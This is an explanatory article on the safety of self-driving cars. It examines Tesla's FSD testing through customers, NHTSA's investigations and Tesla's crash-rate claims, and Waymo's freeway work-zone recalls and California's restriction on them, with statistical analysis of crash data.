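The injury counts alone are not enough to judge whether test driving is unusually dangerous, because the available accounts give the distance driven only as "millions" or "tens of millions" of miles. The 24 injuries over the two years would mean one every 208,000 miles if drivers supervised 5 million miles, or one every 2.1 million miles if they supervised 50 million. A fair comparison would also need the number of drivers, their hours on the road and the injury rate among people who drive ordinary cars for a living.

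Gizmodo reports that injuries increased as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, so the rising count does not show that the software drove more roughly. Some of Waymo's injuries happened in service depots and are little evidence of how its cars behave in traffic.

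## Tesla's trial of driving software in customers' cars

Uber and Avride paid people to watch their test cars, but Tesla relies on its customers to do this. In October 2020, it sent a beta version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to a small group of owners, who tried it on their everyday journeys. FSD can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must still watch the road.

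### From beta test to monthly subscription

Tesla expanded the test in stages. In 2021, it began admitting owners whose recent driving scored high enough on its own measure of caution, and in November 2022 it dropped the score requirement for buyers in North America. In 2024, it replaced "Beta" in the product's name with "Supervised". By then, according to Tesla's release notes, a neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

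Tesla halved the US subscription price of FSD to $99 a month in April 2024 and reportedly stopped selling the software outright in February 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In Europe, Tesla now calls the software Tesla Assisted Driving. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report, says that Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally approved it. The report also says that cars in Belgian and Danish tests had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and that one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen.

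### How the fleet learns

A Tesla does not retrain itself while driving. The company uses fleet learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose events worth recording, such as hard braking by the driver.
2. When a car encounters such an event, it saves a short clip from its cameras and, if the owner has agreed to share data, uploads it.
3. Tesla labels the clips, partly by computer, and retrains its networks on them.
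4. A new network may first run silently in customers' cars. It makes predictions but controls nothing, and the car reports cases where the predictions differ from what the driver did or what happened next. Tesla calls this shadow mode.
5. Tesla sends the new version to customers over the internet.

At a company event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company trained a network to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Tesla collected recordings from its fleet in which this had happened. The end of each recording showed the right answer, so nobody had to label it by hand. Tesla then ran the trained network silently, in "shadow mode", and collected its mistakes for the next round of training. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy said that the company had used 221 triggers for collecting recordings and seven rounds of shadow mode while preparing to drive with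 cameras alone instead of cameras and radar.

Silent comparison is safe because the new version cannot move the car. But other drivers never react to the new version, which is also a limit of replaying recorded traffic. When the software and the driver disagree, the comparison may not show which was right, because the driver could have been careless but lucky.

Karpathy's talks describe how the triggers, the central training and the silent comparison worked at the time, but not how well a new version of FSD must perform before customers receive it. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has asked Tesla about this. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks the company to define "regressions", a measure that appears frequently in Tesla's internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it.

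Federal records also give some idea of how quickly the process corrects dangerous faults. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required crash report seven months later and began work the next day on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' view is impaired. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Tesla can learn little from crashes it does not identify, and NHTSA believes the same limitations could have led to under-reporting.

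### A customer in the test driver's seat

A customer needs a driving licence and a subscription or free trial to supervise FSD. But Tesla requires its taxi service staff to undergo extensive background checks, drug and alcohol tests and training, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Uber's operator in Tempe had at least three weeks of training, while a Tesla customer can start after reading instructions on a screen.

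Tesla monitors customers mainly through the car, which uses a cabin camera and other sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention. It warns inattentive drivers and can suspend their access to FSD after repeated warnings. A company that employs test drivers can also limit their hours, review video of a whole shift and put a second person in the car. Tesla cannot stop a customer from using FSD after a ten-hour working day, when a tired driver may most want help.

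Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was driving.

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine poor-visibility crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. Customers agree to supervise the software when they activate it, but that agreement means little if they misunderstand the task. Their passengers, pedestrians and the drivers of nearby cars have not agreed to take part, and people outside the car usually cannot tell that it is driving itself.

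### The 2023 recalls and two open investigations

Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD in February 2023 because the software could, for example, go straight from a turn-only lane or enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely. That December, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla addressed both recalls with software updates, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December update was enough.

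The agency has since opened two defect investigations of FSD itself. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the second and describes some behavior similar to what the February 2023 recall covered.

| | Opened October 2024 | Opened October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged behavior | Does not detect that glare, fog or dust is impairing the cameras, or warns the driver too late | Runs red lights, enters oncoming lanes, uses the wrong lane at junctions |
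| Vehicles | 2.41 million at first, 3.20 million since March 2026 | 2.88 million |
| Crashes | 9, one of them fatal | 14 at opening, with 23 injuries and no deaths |
| Latest known stage | Engineering analysis | Preliminary evaluation |

Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, and that the agency is checking whether six further crashes are related. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses, it found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has also asked for records about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 快科技, says that Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, and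 that the agency is also examining a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

The 2025 investigation also concerns whether even an attentive driver can intervene in time. Some cars had stopped at a red light and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. Suppose such a car sets off at 2 m/s². If the driver takes one second to notice and another to react, then brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops after about 5 metres. If the driver takes one second longer, it stops after almost 12 metres, probably in the path of crossing traffic. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. If the answer is often no, telling customers to pay more attention will not solve the problem.

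Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, as one would expect of software that stays the same from one drive to the next. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but this does not show that the software now handles similar junctions.

By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and 4 media reports on traffic violations, some of which may describe the same incident. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time to answer, saying that 8,313 records still needed manual review, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for that part of the answer to 23 February. Neither investigation has established a defect, and some investigations end without finding one. In July 2026, the agency closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to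 Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### The claim of 5.1 million miles per major collision

In February 2026, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that cars using FSD travel an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000. For minor collisions, his figures were 1.5 million and 229,000 miles, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). If the comparison were fair, cars using FSD would have about one-seventh as many major collisions per mile.

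One problem with comparing drivers by miles per collision is that they may use different types of road. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Suppose a human driver has a major collision every 400,000 miles in the city and every 2 million miles on freeways (both numbers are invented). A driver who split their miles equally between the two would average one collision every 667,000 miles. A driver who did 80% of their miles on freeways would average one every 1.1 million, and so would look 1.7 times as safe without driving any better.

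Teslas are also newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. They have automatic emergency braking, and their owners may differ from other drivers in age, income and habits. A better comparison would be with the same Tesla models driven by hand on the same roads.

These effects multiply. If road type accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the cars and their owners for another factor of 2, FSD's apparent advantage falls from 7.3 to about 2.2. The true factors could be larger or smaller. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by road type. Those figures would help separate the effect of FSD from that of the car it runs on.

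The result also depends on which crashes count. Tesla has long attributed a crash to its automation if the system was active within five seconds before impact. NHTSA says it uses 15 seconds in its visibility investigation and has used 30 seconds in its general crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. If a driver takes over after the software makes a mistake, struggles to regain control and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. Crash counts may also come from different records, since a car can detect its own collisions while national estimates rely largely on police reports.

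The most serious problem is that the 5.1 million miles figure measures the software and its driver together. If FSD made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 499 out of 500, there would be one crash every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's figure, but the same software without a driver would crash every 10,000 miles. Customers may also switch FSD off before difficult stretches, so the hardest miles would count as manual driving. Press coverage quoted in Off the Kuff's *Tesla robotaxi crash frequency* includes Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the argument for assessing the driver and car together, among the experts who say that Tesla's safety claim does not stand up to scrutiny.

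Even so, the figures could support Tesla's case for supervised use, because a customer benefits if using FSD makes a crash less likely than driving without it. With the invented adjustments above, comparable human drivers would have about 430 major collisions in a billion miles, and customers using FSD would have about 196. Preventing more than 200 major collisions would be a large benefit, which would be lost if Tesla held the software back for years of testing. Widespread use also reveals rare faults that a small test fleet might never encounter.

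The argument holds only if the adjusted comparison still favours FSD, and Tesla has not released enough data for outsiders to check this. The argument also does not justify every way of releasing an update. Tesla could keep most customers on a proven version while trained staff try the new one, although it would then find some rare faults later.

### China's limits on testing through customers

China tightened its rules in 2025. In February, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice requiring carmakers to register software updates with the authorities. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier seconds after its driver took over from the driver-assistance system, and three people died. The ministry called in carmakers less than three weeks later.

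In its published summary of that meeting, the ministry tells companies to test driver assistance thoroughly, define the limits of what it can do, inform users and avoid exaggerated advertising. The explicit limit on customer testing comes from a transcript that Reuters saw at the time. According to the transcript, companies may not use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in cars they have already delivered. They must test it sufficiently and get official approval before releasing it.

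This approach moves the early risk from customers to professional test drivers, but pedestrians and other drivers still share the road with the test cars. It also slows the discovery of rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 hours of driving, 100 test cars that each drive eight hours a day would take about four months, on average, to reveal it. In the earlier example of 100,000 customers' cars, the same fault would appear about once a day.

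In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve new technology in advance. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency restated this policy after Tesla started its taxi service.

### Taxis without monitors

Tesla launched that service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Soon afterwards, videos showed taxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that two of the first 14 crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla later revised its report on one July crash to add that someone had gone to hospital, according to Fortune (2026).

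The fleet had seven of those crashes in roughly its first 250,000 miles, or one every 36,000 miles. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, compared a similar figure with one crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, according to Off the Kuff. That comparison is unfair to Tesla because the two numbers count different things. Tesla's own comparison may make FSD look safer than it is for much the same reason. The federal reports include bumps that human drivers would rarely report. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13645* describes a taxi that backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph with a monitor on board. In another crash, described in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a remote operator had already taken control, so the software may not have been to blame.

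Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without monitors in January 2026. By September, the service had spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Fortune (2026). NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that the agency is deciding whether to investigate a petition's claims that the taxis speed in active school zones. The petition cites three videos and no crashes, and a decision is due around 21 January 2027.

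On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who sees the car making a mistake therefore cannot steer or brake. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), asking how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards and how far it relied on treating some of them as inapplicable. The audit does not test how well the software drives.

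### Eight Cybercab crashes

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Cybercabs had been in eight crashes within two months of the launch. Soha, a Vietnamese news site, dates the underlying federal data to 16 November. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, lists all eight and gives federal report numbers for the four with test drivers:

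| Month | Place | Person supervising | Speed before crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Austin, parking lot | Safety monitor | 8 km/h | Drove into a water-filled pothole |
| September | Austin, parking lot exit | None mentioned | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into it |
| September | Austin, in traffic | None mentioned | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind |
| September | Austin, parking lot | None mentioned | Up to 5 km/h | Crossed a raised edge and a pavement, then dropped off the kerb |
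| September | Philadelphia, highway | Test driver | 85 km/h | Collision with a car, outcome unknown |
| September | Austin, highway | Test driver | 8 km/h | Collision with an SUV, minor injury treated in hospital |
| September | Lehi, Utah, junction | Test driver | 18 km/h | Collision with an SUV, minor injury |
| September | Tampa, highway | Test driver | Stopped | Collision with a car, damage only |

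The list shows that two details in the coverage are wrong. One of the first four crashes, in August, had a safety monitor on board and happened before public rides began, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* describes all four as driverless. One of the supervised crashes was in Austin, where the taxi service started, but Soha places them in states that had not licensed the service.

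Four crashes with test drivers and four in the taxi service do not show that the two are equally risky. Playtech's *Opt incidente cu Tesla Cybercab apar în datele americane* points out that calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven in similar conditions, which the reports do not include. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* adds that the reporting rules differ for driver assistance and that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

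Tesla has withheld the written accounts of all four crashes involving test drivers as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software, the test driver or someone else caused each crash. It earlier withheld similar accounts for its Austin taxis but later released some, including the one about the wooden pole.

In October, Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January. That total excludes miles driven by taxis with monitors and Cybercabs with test drivers. Zero injuries over that distance is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one injury per million miles. Across all 43 Tesla taxi crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph (47 km/h). None of the crashes happened on a highway. The Philadelphia Cybercab was travelling at 85 km/h, which gave it more than three times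 the kinetic energy it would have had at 47 km/h.

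## Waymo's driverless cars on freeways

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars had driven about 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Tesla reported about 3 million between January and October 2026.

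Waymo's cars have nobody on board to correct their mistakes, so the company relies heavily on limiting where and under what conditions they drive. For years it kept them off freeways, even when that made trips longer. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to withdraw them twice in the following year.

### How Waymo adds a new kind of road

Waymo tests new driving conditions in simulation and recreates difficult scenes on a closed course. Test drivers then supervise the cars on public roads. Next, the cars drive without anyone at the wheel, first carrying Waymo employees and then paying passengers. For freeways, the employee stage lasted nearly two years, after Waymo announced in January 2024 that employees in Phoenix would begin taking driverless freeway trips.

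Waymo describes its general approach to deciding when to begin a new deployment in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020). The company combines the results of its different tests with engineering judgement, aiming to show that the deployment creates no unreasonable risk. It does not use a single pass mark, such as a number of miles without a crash.

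One part of the process has a measurable standard. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano and colleagues (2022) describe simulated emergencies that another road user causes, for example by cutting in. They compare collisions and serious injuries under Waymo's software with those under a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger. The comparison is demanding because real drivers are often distracted. But this kind of test would not catch a car driving smoothly into an empty closed lane, because the car would have no emergency to respond to.

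Waymo also releases new software to its cars in stages. According to Waymo's recall reports, its Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board decides on recalls.

Limits on which cars may use freeways can fail. In October 2025, when only some of Waymo's cars were allowed on freeways, a routing error sent one of the others onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but after more than two minutes a fifth swung out and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI reports that two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

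### Thirteen cars in closed work zones

Public freeway rides began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September. The recalls of June and November 2026 cover 24 cases in which a car entered a closed part of a freeway:

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What happened |
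|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed |

The details for April and May come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published. After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The Bay Area cases followed within a month, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his taxi sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it.

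Waymo gives two technical causes. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. In other cases it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

Driving software often chooses between possible paths by adding up penalties, as the simulated braking car did with collisions and lost speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lorry ahead brakes. Staying behind it carries a penalty of 8 points, and slipping between two cones into the empty lane alongside carries 5, so the car enters the closed lane. Raising the penalty for crossing the cones to 50 prevents this, but only if the software recognises that the cones close the lane. If it treats them as separate objects with a gap between them, the penalty never applies. The recall report does not describe Waymo's planning software in this much detail, but the example shows why the company had to repair both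 recognition and priorities.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Separately, Waymo changed its procedures for avoiding planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

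All the affected cars had the update by 29 June. According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dates the return to late July. Both dates may be right if Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without public passengers.

### The November incidents and California's restriction

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. They are presumably among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November.

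The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back, often so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past before an officer blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

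Also on 6 November, Waymo changed where and in what conditions its cars could operate, so that they would encounter fewer closed freeway lanes. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes this sequence from the November recall report.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The order bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

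Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

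The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent repair on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was working on the software and that the interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo had already sent out an update for the problems behind the recalls, but that seems to be true only of the hand-signal recall.

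### Why freeways leave less room for error

Freeways are in some ways simpler than city streets, but Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, has said driving on them is very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

Much of the difficulty comes from speed. A car needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 100 metres from 70 mph (113 km/h). If the software can't immediately interpret some traffic cones, the car can usually brake on a city street to allow more time, but on a freeway it may be among the cones before the software has interpreted them.

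Waymo's remote staff can advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation, but their answers take time. A car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Stopping on a freeway to wait for advice is also dangerous, as the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed.

The autonomous-vehicle specialist Philip Koopman suggests another cause. According to Clubic, he thinks Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to an "end-to-end" system that learns from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote. Such a system can make mistakes when something familiar appears in an unusual context. This would fit the May cases, but Koopman is an outsider, and Waymo's recall report does not list the training method as a cause. Hand-written rules can also fail to cover an unusual layout.

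### Rare situations and the difficulty of testing a fix

Waymo employees had been taking driverless freeway trips for almost two years before public service began, and the earliest case in the June recall came five months after it began. Testing evidently did not expose the fault clearly enough to delay the launch. Roadworks are hard to sample because crews lay out the cones differently each time, often at night, and remove them by morning, but a larger fleet passes more roadworks.

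When the fault appeared, it affected groups of cars, as is likely when every car runs the same software. If the cars did not all arrive at once, the company could guard against the fault even before anyone understands it, by sending the rest of the fleet another way as soon as one car enters a closed lane.

Grouping also makes a quiet period weaker evidence that a repair worked. The 13 cars in the June recall entered work zones on three dates in about six months of public service, or one date every two months. If that rate had continued after the June repair, there would have been about a 20% chance of no such date between 25 June and 1 October. Waymo's November count begins on 1 October, so someone looking at the record in late September might have concluded that the repair worked. At the old rate, the chance of seeing no entries would fall to 5% after about six months.

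This calculation assumes that the dates are independent and that the amount of freeway driving and roadworks stayed constant, and both assumptions are doubtful. Waymo added Austin's freeways in September and its fleet grew, so the 11 cases in October and November might have happened because the repair failed, because the cars passed many more closures, or both. The DMV's reasoning does not depend on the exact rate. It pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

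The rate of wrong entries per closure would be more informative. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 10,000 freeway closures before the repair and wrongly entered 13 times. If they passed another 10,000 after the repair and entered 11 times, the repair would have achieved little. If they passed 100,000 and entered 11 times, it would have cut the error rate by more than 90%, though the remaining errors might still be too many. Neither the recall reports nor the DMV's statements give the number of closures.

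Waymo can check, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe, that new software no longer makes the known mistakes, but the software may still fail at a work zone with a different gap between its cones. The limit on where cars could drive, which Waymo introduced on 6 November, could keep them away from closures the company knew about, but not from temporary closures missing from its records.

### Flooded roads and stopped school buses

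On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-based controls and changes to their maps, and recalled 3,791 of them. It could restrict them quickly because they needed only instructions on where and when not to drive, rather than a new driving skill. But CBS News reports that in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the early restrictions were too narrow. The permanent repair was still in development when NHTSA wrote to Waymo about the recall, and the agency required an amended report describing the repair.

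The school-bus fault came from an August 2025 update that changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses. After the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could treat a car correctly waiting for a stopped bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

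As with the cones, the software gave priority to the wrong one of two aims. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on the cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall in December after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

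On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether Waymo's update had adequately fixed the problem. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

These later incidents may not all have the same cause. In Austin, one car stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator gave the wrong advice, better driving software alone would not prevent a repeat. The November 2025 update may have fixed the fault it was written for, while cars could still pass stopped buses for other reasons. Engineers need to know the cause because a software fault calls for a better software test, while an operator error calls for better training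 or tighter limits on what remote staff can approve.

In all three cases, Waymo was quicker to restrict or change the software than to show that the change was enough. Keeping every car off freeways is the easiest fix to check, because Waymo only has to confirm that none are there.

### Waymo's overall crash record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The study, one of the more careful independent comparisons, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

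The study compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places over the same period. Because the federal reports include trivial bumps, the researchers tried to count only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They first removed duplicate reports and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no crash had occurred. Then they judged the severity of each remaining crash. A deployed airbag counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

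Across all the companies, only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or about one every 780,000 miles. If that rate is 68% below that of human drivers, people have roughly one every 250,000 miles. With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Across all four cities, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes.

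Some of the study's limits probably make Waymo's record look worse than it is. Companies are more likely than private drivers to report every crash that qualifies, and a minor collision can break an expensive sensor. The researchers may also have overestimated or underestimated which crashes people would report. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

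The study ends almost a year before Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public, so it provides hardly any evidence about how well the cars drive on freeways.

Waymo's own figures to the end of 2025 show 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 83% fewer that set off an airbag and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, compared with human drivers in the same cities. The IIHS figure for injury crashes is very close to Waymo's, which is reassuring, although both depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. Potter reports that Waymo has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

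Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more someone ran into it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. Fault was mixed or unclear in the other four, including one in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. Two federal agencies are investigating that crash.

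These accounts come from Waymo, which benefits if they favor its cars, but it is hard to blame a car for being hit from behind at a red light. The reviewers found that the Waymo cars' own mistakes nearly always came from too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place. In the freeway work zones, however, the cars were not cautious enough and kept going.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous setting

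A fleet's crash rate is an average weighted by where it drives:

overall rate = sum over all settings of (share of miles × crash rate in that setting)

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles everywhere and Waymo has 1.28, as the IIHS figures imply. Now suppose that one in every 10,000 Waymo miles is through freeway roadworks, where its crash rate is 200 per million miles, 50 times the human rate. Those miles would raise Waymo's overall rate by only 0.02, to 1.30, which is still about 67.5% below the human rate. A journalist or regulator checking only the overall rate would miss the serious new danger to crews working in closed lanes.

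The numbers for roadworks are invented. Nobody has reported a collision in the cases from October and November, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 11 incursions had been independent trials, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 24% per incursion, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker still where cars followed one another into the same empty lane, because those incursions were not independent. A crash count is also a poor warning of a fault that regularly brings fast cars close to people on foot, because it stays at zero until someone is hit.

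Average crash rates also don't show who bears the risk. A passenger who takes a Waymo instead of driving home tired probably benefits from the lower crash rate, while a road worker faces the added danger whether or not they ever use the service. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who usually rely on eye contact with a driver.

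### What Waymo and the regulator say

Waymo told reporters that the freeway encounters in California caused no collisions or injuries, and it called them "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter). The company described its November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands (quoted in Wilkins). It says its cars make roads safer by reducing crashes due to impairment, distraction and human error. Its city service continues, with more than half a million trips a week.

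The DMV says driverless freeway driving poses "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars have repeatedly entered places where people are working. It did not suspend Waymo's service on other roads. The company must show that it has corrected the problem, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Potter reports that the agency has set no timetable.

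The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on city streets, as the evidence suggests, and still not be ready for freeway roadworks. On freeways, the DMV has the better case. It is hard to accept 24 cases as "isolated" when they include several groups of cars, and the cars kept entering closed lanes after three attempts to prevent this, in April, in June and on 6 November.

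The restriction will lead some passengers to take human-driven cars on the freeway and others to ride in a Waymo on city streets, which have more crashes per mile. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways, the restriction could cause more crashes than it prevents. Nobody can calculate whether it does without separate freeway figures. A repair that covered only work zones would recover most of the lost benefit.

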